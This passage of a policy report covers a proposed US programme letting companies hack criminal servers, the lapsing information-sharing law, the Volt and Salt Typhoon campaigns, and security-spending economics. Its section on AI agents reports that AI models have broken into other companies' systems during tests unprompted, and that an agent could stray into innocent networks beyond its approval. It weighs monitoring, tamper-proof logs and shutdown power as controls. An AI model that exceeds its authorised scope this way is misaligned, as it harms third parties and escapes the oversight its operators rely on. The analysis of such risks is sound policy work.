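Uren thinks the fears of escalation are overblown. Even NotPetya brought no serious consequences for the government behind it, and he doubts that a state would complain because someone had hacked criminals on its territory. American intelligence agencies also have their own reasons to block operations against foreign governments. He is probably right that one wiped server would not start a war. But the Western response to NotPetya, a Russian attack, is poor evidence of how Russia would respond to an attack by an American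 company. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* (2026) cites the disruption of Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking operation. Its members flooded their opponents with traffic and stopped once they learned that they were attacking the FBI, but a private company wouldn't have that protection.

The presumption also gives companies less reason to investigate their targets. In CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?*, the security consultant Davi Ottenheimer objects that it rewards people for knowing as little as possible about a target, since ignorance keeps the operation lawful. The duty to stop may not correct this, because the memorandum's examples of overreach all concern Americans and their computers. None covers a company that breaks into a gang's server and finds intelligence officers at work there. The directors could address this by requiring companies to report any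 sign of a state connection.

CSIS proposes that the government draw up a list of approved targets and share the intelligence behind it with the companies, which would rightly put the burden of proof on the government. But CSIS also warns that distinguishing criminals from the state could take months, and by then the gang may have moved to new servers. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests it would take that long in Russia. Nick Leiserson of IST identifies a similar problem at the fourth step, where checking for conflicts uses up much of the time that companies are supposed to save. In 2018 Trump himself abolished an earlier system of such checks so that military commanders could act more freely.

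### An unfinished programme

The directors had until 11 October 2026 to write the operating procedures. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. By then, there was no public sign that the procedures were finished or that any company had joined. Some of this may stay secret because parts of the procedures have to follow a classified annex.

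The lack of payment terms is a serious obstacle. Federal agencies generally can't accept free services, so the work needs funding. Leiserson said in August that he had not seen a budget for it. According to Lawfare, the administration has obtained $1 billion for other offensive cyber operations while cutting roughly $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence.

Joshua Steinman, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, expects many companies to be interested. He regards criminal gangs as easy targets that companies can take on while government staff do the most sensitive work. Start-ups that want government contracts may be interested, but large technology companies have more to lose, including foreign customers, and Wysopal has said he does not want to take part. CSIS reports that companies also fear reprisals against their employees, particularly from Mexican drug cartels, which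 the programme could target. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency, and asking Congress for temporary legal protection.

There would be little outside scrutiny. The directors must report on the programme within 180 days and then every year, but only to two White House officials. Citizen Lab's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026) summarises an essay in which Ron Deibert had warned that using private firms would complicate oversight. Michael Garcia, a former official at the federal cybersecurity agency, wanted courts to oversee the operations, as they do when Microsoft takes down a botnet. A judge would be slower than the two directors but would have no stake in the programme's success.

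### Stolen models and AI agents

The programme would do little for an AI company that lost its model weights to a foreign intelligence service, because the service is plainly part of a government and so is not a permitted target. If a criminal gang took the weights, a participating company could enter the gang's servers, but only to delete the copies it could find.

AI companies could also supply the hacking tools. Reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use the company's Mythos model for offensive operations. The memorandum neither mentions nor excludes operations run by AI agents, and Just Security says the administration is probably open to them. Agents would suit a programme that has to pursue hundreds of groups with limited staff.

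But agents would make government supervision much harder, and the legal exemption depends on that supervision. A human team can telephone an official when it finds something unexpected, but an agent might take thousands of steps after a single written approval and could follow a gang's connection into an innocent company's network before anyone noticed. Chertoff points out that an agent that ignores its limits is by definition outside government supervision, so the company could be liable for whatever it did. AI models have already broken into other companies' systems during tests without anyone telling them to.

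Just Security proposes eight guardrails for operations that use AI. Before any operation, companies would test the AI system on a realistic simulated network, and senior officials would certify it and explain their decision to congressional committees. During operations, staff would monitor the system in real time, keep tamper-proof logs and be able to shut it down. The government would limit these operations to targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, punish breaches more severely than in other operations, and tell Congress whenever a system exceeded its limits.

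Monitoring and the power to shut a system down are the most urgent of these, because the duty to stop does little good if the company discovers the overreach an hour later. Even with both in place, the directors would have to decide what they are approving. If they approve only a goal, such as disabling a gang's servers, the agent makes most of the choices that the memorandum reserves for officials. Approving each step instead would sacrifice most of the speed that made an agent attractive.

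## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act: pooling what companies and government know

Far more companies can share what they learn from being attacked than will ever hack an attacker's server, even as government contractors. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in 2015 to remove the legal reasons for withholding that information, and AI companies now want something similar for attacks on their models.

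The potential benefit is large. Suppose an attacker uses the same malicious website against ten companies in turn, with an even chance of success each time. If the companies don't share warnings, the attacker can expect five successes. If the first company to catch the attack warns the rest at once and they block the website, the attacker can expect only one. If three more companies face the attack before the warning arrives, the attacker can expect about 2.5. In the inequality, a warning lowers s for everyone who receives it in time and raises C, because the attacker has to set up a new website.

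The company that sends the warning gets little of this benefit, since it has already dealt with the attack. It gains only if other companies warn it in the future, but it takes on any legal risk immediately.

### Why companies keep quiet

Before 2015, a company's lawyers could find several reasons not to share information about cyber threats. Monitoring a network can mean reading employees' and customers' messages, which privacy and wiretap laws restrict. Customers might sue over what the company shared. Competitors that regularly exchange information can look like a cartel. The press might obtain a company's report to the government through a public records request, or a regulator might use the report to fine the company.

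The government addressed the antitrust problem first. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat data. Such data is usually technical and does not include information about prices or business plans. But the statement only described how the two agencies interpreted the law. A later administration could withdraw it, and it did not bind courts hearing private lawsuits.

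Congress wrote the protection into law the following year. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out the main provisions, and Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, adds the limits on regulators. Together they answer most of the lawyers' objections:

| Reason to keep quiet | What the Act provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring may be illegal | Authority to monitor networks for security purposes | Hacking back remains illegal |
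| Someone may sue over the sharing | Liability protection for companies that follow the Act's rules | Customers can still sue over the poor security that let the attacker in |
| Sharing may look like collusion | An antitrust exemption for exchanging threat data | Fixing prices remains illegal |
| The report may become public | Exemption from federal and state disclosure laws | News of the attack may get out in other ways |
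| A regulator may use the report | Limits on regulatory use | A regulator can investigate the breach with other evidence |
| The data may help a rival | Sharing is voluntary | The company has no protection if a rival benefits |

The Act does least to address companies' concerns about reputation and competition. It lets a company decide what to share and with whom, but a company that fears embarrassment can share nothing.

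The main controversy in 2015 was privacy. Critics worried that companies would give the government personal data about their customers, so the Act requires companies to remove personal information that has nothing to do with the threat. It also lets the government use the data only for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service, recent inspector general reviews have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act.

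### The path of one indicator

An indicator is a technical sign, such as a malicious web address, that an attack is coming, under way or over. Most industries have a sharing centre, a membership body that collects indicators from companies and distributes them. The financial industry's centre, FS-ISAC, was Microsoft's co-plaintiff against TrickBot. The federal system for sharing indicators is Automated Indicator Sharing, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials, CISA, as the Act. A hypothetical attack on a bank shows how the sharing centres and the federal system work together.

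1. A bank employee opens an email attachment, and the security staff notice the computer contacting an unfamiliar website. They record the web address and the file's digital fingerprint.
2. The email mentions a customer by name. The staff delete the name, which would not help anyone recognise the attack.
3. The bank sends the indicator to its sharing centre, which can leave out the bank's name when it alerts other members.
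4. The centre submits the indicator to the government. It can do this by hand or through a server connected to the federal system, and the Act can protect it either way.
5. Officials compare the address with what their agencies know. An intelligence agency may have seen it during a classified operation. The government can often release an address like this without revealing how it was found.
6. The federal server sends the indicator to every participant. Their security equipment can block the address automatically, without waiting for a person to read a report.
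7. The bank gets back more than it sent, perhaps including other addresses that the same attacker uses.

The government contributes most at the fifth step, because it has secret sources that no company has. Without that step, the federal system would only be a larger version of the sharing centre.

### Why the automated system lost volume

In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators shared through the automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Officials attributed much of the fall to one federal agency that stopped contributing because it was worried about the security of the transfer. The inspector general also criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep contributors.

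The Congressional Research Service notes that the system mainly shares indicators supplied by government agencies, so companies were mostly receiving data rather than pooling their own. The collapse after one agency left therefore shows how far the system depended on one large source. It is much weaker evidence of how willing companies were to share, because they could still exchange data through sharing centres and commercial services that the inspector general did not count.

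Volume was a poor measure in any case. An earlier inspector general's review had found that many indicators came with too little context to be useful. A defender can't tell from an internet address alone who is using it, what they want, or whether they have since abandoned it. If the address belongs to a shared server, blocking it may also cut off legitimate customers.

### Planning together

CISA tried a different approach in August 2021, when it set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Staff from agencies and large technology, telecommunications and security companies use it to discuss threats directly and plan their responses in advance.

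The first major test came that December, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. An indicator feed could list addresses used in attempts to exploit the flaw, but defenders more urgently needed to know which products contained it. Companies and officials exchanged information in a shared chat channel, and CISA published a running list of affected products. Early in 2022, before Russia invaded Ukraine, members also planned for possible Russian attacks on American companies.

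Both cases involved questions that automatically sharing an address could not have settled. The group's achievements are harder to assess. The expected wave of Russian attacks on the United States did not arrive, but Russia may never have planned one. Critics, including some members, complained that it was unclear who could join and what the group was for. As it grew, companies also had reason to be more careful about what they said in front of each other. Direct discussion depends on trust, so adding participants is much harder than with an automated feed.

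### A law on short extensions

The Act had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025. Its protections have since lapsed and returned twice:

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| To 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| To 30 September 2026 | In force under a funding act |
| To 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

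Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) takes the dates of the lapses from CISA's guidance. The February extension was retroactive to the original expiry, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. It therefore covered companies that had kept sharing during the gaps, though they couldn't have known then that they would be covered.

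Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the Act itself. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's past work on online content. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the agency with the law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. Thirty-five business groups have asked the negotiators to keep the extension.

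The lapses accidentally tested how much the legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without it, information sharing between companies and even the market for security services might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from sharing.

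His members are the companies least likely to stop sharing, since threat data is part of their business and they already have agreements with each other. A company considering sharing for the first time has neither, and nobody would notice if it decided not to. The protection may therefore matter more for starting an exchange than for continuing one, which is relevant to AI companies that have only begun to share.

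The White House has tried to fill some of the gap with a memo, dated 7 December 2026, that gave agencies twelve months to encourage voluntary reporting and propose ways to reduce any resulting liability. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, reports that the memo also covers sharing within industry. Regulators can promise not to punish companies for what they volunteer, but only Congress can stop customers from suing. The Act was still due to expire four days after the memo's date.

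### Mandatory reports

Congress had already concluded that voluntary sharing gave the government incomplete information. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

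CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. The rule was still under review when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agency had added more detail about attackers' techniques to its existing form.

Even a finished CIRCIA rule would not replace the 2015 Act. Under CIRCIA, companies report to the government occasionally, usually after the damage is done. The Act lets companies and the government share information continuously with one another, including about failed attacks. An attacker could work through ten companies in much less than the 72 hours CIRCIA allows for reporting. Mandatory reports are more useful for punishing attackers, since investigators can compare many incidents and a government can't respond to an attack it never hears about.

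### What AI companies share

Leading AI companies support the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee by the forum's executive director, describes a voluntary agreement that all six have joined. The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models.

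Such an exchange could have helped in the 2025 espionage case, where Anthropic could see only its own part of the operation. If it had sent the other five some technical details of the accounts, each could have searched its own records for them.

Besides the forum, a possible channel is the AI sharing centre that the Trump administration proposed in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre would distribute warnings about AI security to critical infrastructure sectors, so it would serve hospitals and power companies as well as the developers of frontier models. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since had little visible role in AI security. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that in October 2026 CISA was missing from the government's latest project.

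Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than create new ones, because the people involved already trust each other. He also wants the channels to focus on information that someone can act on. The forum has an interest in the first recommendation because it runs one of the channels, but experience with the automated system supports the second. The two bodies could divide the work, with the forum helping developers compare attacks on their models and a public centre warning the companies that use them.

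Both would face doubts about what the law protects. The 2015 Act doesn't mention AI. If intruders break into a developer's network to copy its model weights, the addresses and tools they use are ordinary threat indicators. Distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's outputs, is harder to classify because the attacker may be a customer with a working account. The Act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. A lawyer could argue that opening thousands of accounts under false names goes well beyond that, but a cautious company may not want to be the first to test the argument. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he told Roll Call that Congress should add distillation attacks to them.

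If the Act does not apply, neither does its antitrust exemption. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that AI companies were sharing little information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The White House had promised to help them coordinate in an April memorandum on distillation. The essay argues that narrow security exchanges would probably survive in court, where a judge would weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. But a company's lawyers would have to repeat that analysis for each new kind of exchange, while attackers kept changing their methods.

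The essay proposes repeating the steps of 2014 and 2015. First the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would issue a statement on AI security. Then Congress would pass a safe harbour, a rule shielding companies from liability when they coordinate on a specified list of AI risks. The author's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, has formally asked the agencies to issue the statement.

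The order makes sense, because the agencies could act quickly while Congress has struggled even to renew a law that almost everyone supports. The list is the difficult part. Sharing the technical signature of a network of fake accounts resembles what the agencies approved in 2014, but sharing news of a dangerous capability may reveal what a competitor is about to release. If the companies then agreed to delay their releases, they would be restricting supply, which antitrust law exists to prevent. They could also face antitrust liability for agreeing to refuse the same customer, even if each could lawfully have done so alone. A workable safe harbour would protect the sharing of warnings and leave each company to decide how to respond.

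### Six rivals and thousands of firms

A small group has some advantages over a national system. Six companies can meet in one room, check a warning by telephone, and notice if one of them never shares anything. In a system with thousands of participants, most can take indicators and contribute nothing without anyone complaining. The forum's members also run similar products, so a warning from one is likely to be relevant to the others.

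But it is harder for a company to stay anonymous in a small group. When a bank reports an attack through its sharing centre, the victim could be any of a great many banks. In a group of six, the other members could often guess which one it was. An AI company that described how it caught a distillation campaign might also show its competitors how it monitors customers, which abilities attackers most wanted to copy, and how long it took to notice. Two regional banks in different states can exchange similar details without much risk because they hardly compete.

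Sharing warnings also helps less when there are fewer companies, if each faces only one attack. In the earlier example, instant warnings cut the attacker's expected successes among ten companies from 5 to 1, a fall of 80%. Among three companies, instant warnings would cut expected successes from 1.5 to about 0.9, a fall of 42%. But AI companies face the same attackers repeatedly, and one distillation campaign can use thousands of accounts. If attackers reuse payment details or software across those accounts, discovering one account can expose many others, and the benefit of sharing is closer to what a large group would get.

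The companies' interests align most when the attacker is a foreign developer that could take customers from all of them. They align less when one company has lost its model weights through its own carelessness. A prompt warning would help the other five protect themselves, but they could also use it to try to win over the victim's customers, and the legal protections in the 2015 Act would not change that. The group could reduce the problem by sending sensitive reports through a neutral body that removes the company's name and unnecessary detail. With only six members, though, this would work better for a fake account than for a major theft, where the others could more easily guess the victim.

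The forum's membership also limits sharing, because a customer blocked by all six companies can try a developer outside it. That developer may have fewer security staff and may never have received the warning. The 2015 Act protects any company that follows its rules, whichever group it belongs to, and an AI safe harbour would need to be equally open.

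## Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon: private defence and state punishment

A company that receives a warning still has to pay for the defences that would stop the attack. In two long Chinese hacking campaigns, which researchers call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, American companies decided how much to spend on defence, and the US government decided whether to punish the hackers. The Volt Typhoon hackers were still breaking into networks in October 2026.

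### Sabotage and espionage

Volt Typhoon targets the companies that supply power, water, transport and communications. Microsoft publicly described the campaign in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and US agencies issued their first warning that May. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* reported that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years and that their victims included organisations in Guam, where the United States has major military bases.

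Their behaviour didn't look like spying, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war. The hackers got in through routers and firewalls, stole an administrator's password, and used the network's own management tools, which gave security software little to detect. After that they did almost nothing except come back for fresh passwords. At one victim they probably copied the database of user accounts from three servers over four years. In one confirmed case they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second.

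Salt Typhoon spied on telephone and internet companies. The campaign became public in September 2024, and Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, later said that her agency had first seen the hackers on federal networks. Critics have faulted the carriers for not detecting them. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*, the hackers got into at least nine American carriers and collected audio and data from senior officials, including Donald Trump. Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) adds that they reached the systems that handle wiretap requests, from which Chinese intelligence could have learned whom the United States was watching.

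| | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Power, water, transport and communications companies | Telephone and internet companies |
| Apparent purpose | Disruption in a crisis or war | Espionage |
| Active since | 2019 or earlier | 2019 or earlier |
| Became public | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| Usual way in | Known and previously unknown flaws in network equipment | Publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses |

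### Why a company stops at $1.24 million

If carriers could have repaired the flaws that Salt Typhoon used, they may have failed to do so partly because, as Nye points out, poor security often harms the country more than it harms the firm. The economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of security spending in 2002, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it. In the model, a company chooses the spending that maximises the reduction in its own expected loss minus the cost of the security.

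Suppose a company has a chance v of a breach if it spends nothing extra, and spending z reduces that chance to v/(αz + 1). The number α measures how effective the spending is. Let v be 0.5 and α be 1 for each $1 million, and let a breach cost the company $10 million. The figures are invented, but the method is general:

1. With no extra spending, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10, or $5 million.
2. Spending z million dollars reduces the expected loss to 5/(z + 1). The net benefit is therefore 5 − 5/(z + 1) − z.
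3. The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when 5/(z + 1)² = 1.
4. So z + 1 is the square root of 5, about 2.24. The company spends about $1.24 million and has a 22% risk of a breach.
5. Now suppose a breach costs society as a whole $100 million, including the company's $10 million. The condition becomes 50/(z + 1)² = 1, the best spending is about $6.07 million, and the risk falls to 7%.

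The extra $4.83 million would save society about $15.3 million in expected losses, but only $1.5 million of that would go to the company, so spending it would leave the company $3.3 million worse off. Even a careful, well-informed company would have reason to stop at $1.24 million. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) makes the same argument about the private sector in general, calling such underinvestment rational.

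In this example, an owner would spend nothing on security unless a breach would cost it more than $2 million. Many of Volt Typhoon's victims had far less at stake than the country did. Some were small organisations that provided critical services to larger ones, and Lohn notes that small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. That limit is $1.84 million for the company and $18.4 million for society, and both answers are well below it. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes a version of their model that includes harm to others, which raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of that expected harm. The expected harm to others here is $45 million, so the increase would be at most $16.6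 million.

The 37% limit depends on how spending reduces risk. *SECAdvisor* (2023) gives the condition as log-convexity, which means roughly that each additional dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the one before. The limit fails if, for example, a company faces an expected loss of $5 million, and $3 million of security would eliminate the risk but anything less would achieve nothing. The company should then spend the $3 million, which is 60% of the expected loss.

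The model also treats the attacker's behaviour as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and benefits, and finds that Gordon and Loeb's recommended spending is generally too low and that a defender might sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss. Intelligence services choose their targets and adapt, so the worked example is better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

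### A telecoms security rule that lasted ten months

Before 2025 the US government let carriers make most of their own security decisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework that describes good security outcomes without telling companies how to achieve them. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile say their practices are consistent with it, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). AT&T and Verizon were still among Salt Typhoon's reported victims.

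On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to close the gap by ruling that a 1994 wiretapping law requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It said a carrier was unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password at login, and that leaving known flaws unrepaired would also appear to break the law. The ruling took effect immediately. The commission also proposed rules that would have required a much wider range of communications companies to write security plans.

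Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. In October they listed what carriers had done voluntarily since Salt Typhoon, such as repairing flaws faster and searching harder for intruders. On 20 November a new FCC majority voted two to one to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. It argued that the 1994 law concerns wiretaps in one part of a carrier's network and gives the FCC no power over security everywhere else. It also objected that the earlier commission had acted without public comment. The associations said in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that the decision let companies keep the agility they need to respond to changing threats.

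The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, thought the law did impose a duty to keep networks secure. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she wrote that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state hackers. She had proposed a new rulemaking with public comment, but the majority declined.

The majority's legal objection is reasonable, because the law's text refers to interception within a carrier's "switching premises". But that is a reason to write a better rule or ask Congress for clearer powers, and the FCC did not replace the ruling with any binding requirement. Its claim that the ruling was ineffective is much weaker, because it says in the same order that Salt Typhoon exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which the ruling required carriers to fix.

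The order also says carriers have taken their voluntary steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk". In the worked example, a carrier could meet that standard by spending $1.24 million, because it would naturally measure only its own risk. The carriers may well have improved their security by more than that amount would buy, but outsiders can't tell because the FCC set no targets.

The government has also tried to keep Chinese carriers out of American networks, but its restrictions were incomplete. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that House investigators found three state-owned firms still had equipment, data centre space or network connections in the country. One firm's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Chinese experts quoted in a Global Times article, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes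 cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), said the accusations misunderstood how global communications work. Their objection is reasonable for the routes, because internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about its purpose.

### Deleting malware from private machines

When owners don't remove an intruder's tools, the government sometimes does it for them. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email program, to install web shells, small pieces of code that let them control a server remotely. Microsoft released fixes and many owners cleaned up their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of March. In April the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had sent a command through each remaining web shell that made the server delete it. The FBI didn't tell the owners beforehand or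 ask for their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. It tried to notify them afterwards.

The FBI used a similar method against Volt Typhoon in December 2023. The hackers had been hiding behind the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers in American homes and small offices. Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer fixed flaws in them. Owners had little reason to replace them, because they still worked and the hackers were using them against other targets. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes how the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers and blocked their contact with the rest of the botnet.

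These operations had better legal safeguards than Cyber Command's reported changes to TrickBot's settings on American computers. A judge approved the FBI's operations, and the FBI limited what it touched and tried to inform the owners. In the router case, it tested its commands first and did not collect the content of anyone's communications.

The same limits made the operations less effective. The FBI did not fix the original flaws in the Exchange servers or look for other malware on them. Restarting a router undid the protection against reinfection, and the owner still had to replace the old device. The FBI had therefore removed one infection but had not changed the owner's reasons for neglecting security.

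After losing the KV Botnet, Volt Typhoon soon came to rely more on a replacement it had been using since late 2023. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, calls it Silent Train (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). The hackers link several hijacked devices into a chain, work through it for about four hours on average, and then dismantle it. They can build a new chain in under two minutes. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, said the system was hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down".

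Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and rail organisations, but Horka warned that Lumen had not seen everything. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities.

Horka was struck by how much effort the hackers put into hiding, so the takedown probably did make their work harder. But it did not make it hard enough, since in April 2026 CISA and its foreign partners still described such covert networks as "low-cost, low-risk", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

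American officials have meanwhile begun targeting the suppliers. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms that a company in Nanjing had allegedly built and operated. Victims of the platforms' users included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate. Lumen had shared threat intelligence from its own investigation. Losing a platform that many hackers use should hurt more than losing a few hundred old routers, though the company can presumably build another.

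### Sanctions on contractors, and a trade truce

The United States first formally blamed anyone for Salt Typhoon on 17 January 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Chinese cybersecurity company, affiliate for Salt Typhoon hacks*. In the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025), the outgoing Biden administration announced sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company that it said was directly involved. It also sanctioned a Shanghai hacker over a separate intrusion into the Treasury's network. It had sanctioned three other Chinese companies for hacking in the previous ten months, and the Treasury has since sanctioned others.

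Sanctions freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. A contractor that works for Chinese intelligence may have no American assets or customers to lose. If sanctions hurt it, China's Ministry of State Security can hire another contractor, since the ministry has close ties to several such companies, according to the Treasury. In terms of the inequality, the probability of a government response was fairly high, but the penalty was small and did not fall on the people who ordered the spying.

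Sanctions on the ministry itself would have been a more serious penalty. In early December 2025, about two weeks after the FCC withdrew its ruling, the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to impose them. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) attributes the halt to a trade truce from 30 October. Washington had agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese imports, and Beijing had agreed to hold off on requiring export licences for rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) reports that the administration had still made no public response to Salt Typhoon.

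Nye expected economic ties to restrain an attacker, because it would share in the damage. Here the ties protected the attacker, because China could spy on American telephone companies without harming trade, while the United States risked its supply of rare earths if it punished China. Entanglement therefore reduced r, the chance of a response, but did little to reduce the value of the espionage.

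Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios that earlier administrations had also toned down their criticism of China during economic talks, and that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations were still available. The US government may have retaliated in secret. China could learn from that if it recognised the retaliation, but other states thinking of copying Salt Typhoon would see only the shelved sanctions.

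### What Volt Typhoon's restraint proves

Siebens and Pytlak regard the constant stream of low-level intrusions as a sign that past deterrence efforts have failed or are severely limited. They cite two goals that the US government set in 2018: the continued absence of cyberattacks amounting to a use of force, and a lasting reduction in less serious but still destabilising attacks. As far as is publicly known, the United States has met the first goal, but the two Typhoon campaigns show that it is far from meeting the second.

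Salt Typhoon is the simpler case, since the United States plainly did not deter the spying. Volt Typhoon is harder to judge because the hackers broke in but, as far as is publicly known, have not switched anything off. A defender of deterrence can say that China has been able to cause disruption for years and has held back because it fears the response.

But China would also hold back if it were saving its access for a war. Turning off the water in an American town on an ordinary day would bring China little benefit and prompt utilities everywhere to search for intruders. Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two explanations:

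| Evidence | If China fears retaliation | If China is saving its access |
|---|---|---|
| Records of Chinese decisions | Officials reject disruption because of the likely American response | Officials reject it because it would waste the access |
| A crisis in which disruption would help China | The hackers hold back | The hackers act |
| Countries that can't retaliate strongly | China disrupts services there | China waits there too |

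The comparison with weaker countries is the most practical, since researchers could start on it now, without access to Chinese secrets and without waiting for a crisis. They would have to allow for the fact that China may want different things from different countries. A third explanation is that the hackers can't reliably cause the damage that officials fear. Engineers could test this on copies of the affected control systems.

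For now, the years without a disruptive attack are weak evidence for deterrence, though they count against the view that any state with access to critical infrastructure will quickly use that access. The continued intrusions are strong evidence that the United States has not deterred China from preparing for such an attack. If war came, the United States would have to rely on China's fear of retaliation when China had most to gain from disruption.

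China may also be deterring the United States. Easterly, then head of CISA, warned Congress in January 2024 that China's aims included causing panic and deterring "our ability to marshal military might and citizen will", as quoted in ASIS International's *FBI*. A hidden capability can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, and China denies having this one. By publicising Volt Typhoon, American officials helped utilities look for intruders, but they may also have communicated a threat that China had never made openly.

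### Who pays to defend an AI company

A company that trains a frontier model faces the same gap between private and social losses. If a foreign state copied its model weights, the company would lose some of its lead over competitors, but it could keep selling access to the model. The country might face a rival with the same capability. Without government intervention, the company would base its security spending on its own loss.

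The gap is larger if the aim is to deter the theft. Under the earlier inequality, the defender had to keep the chance of success below 0.026 when the prize was worth 1,000 to the attacker. If that chance is the same as the breach risk in the Gordon–Loeb example, lowering it to 0.026 would cost about $18.2 million, nearly fifteen times what the company would choose to spend. Real security costs would be very different, but a company would have the same reason to stop spending before it reached the level needed for deterrence.

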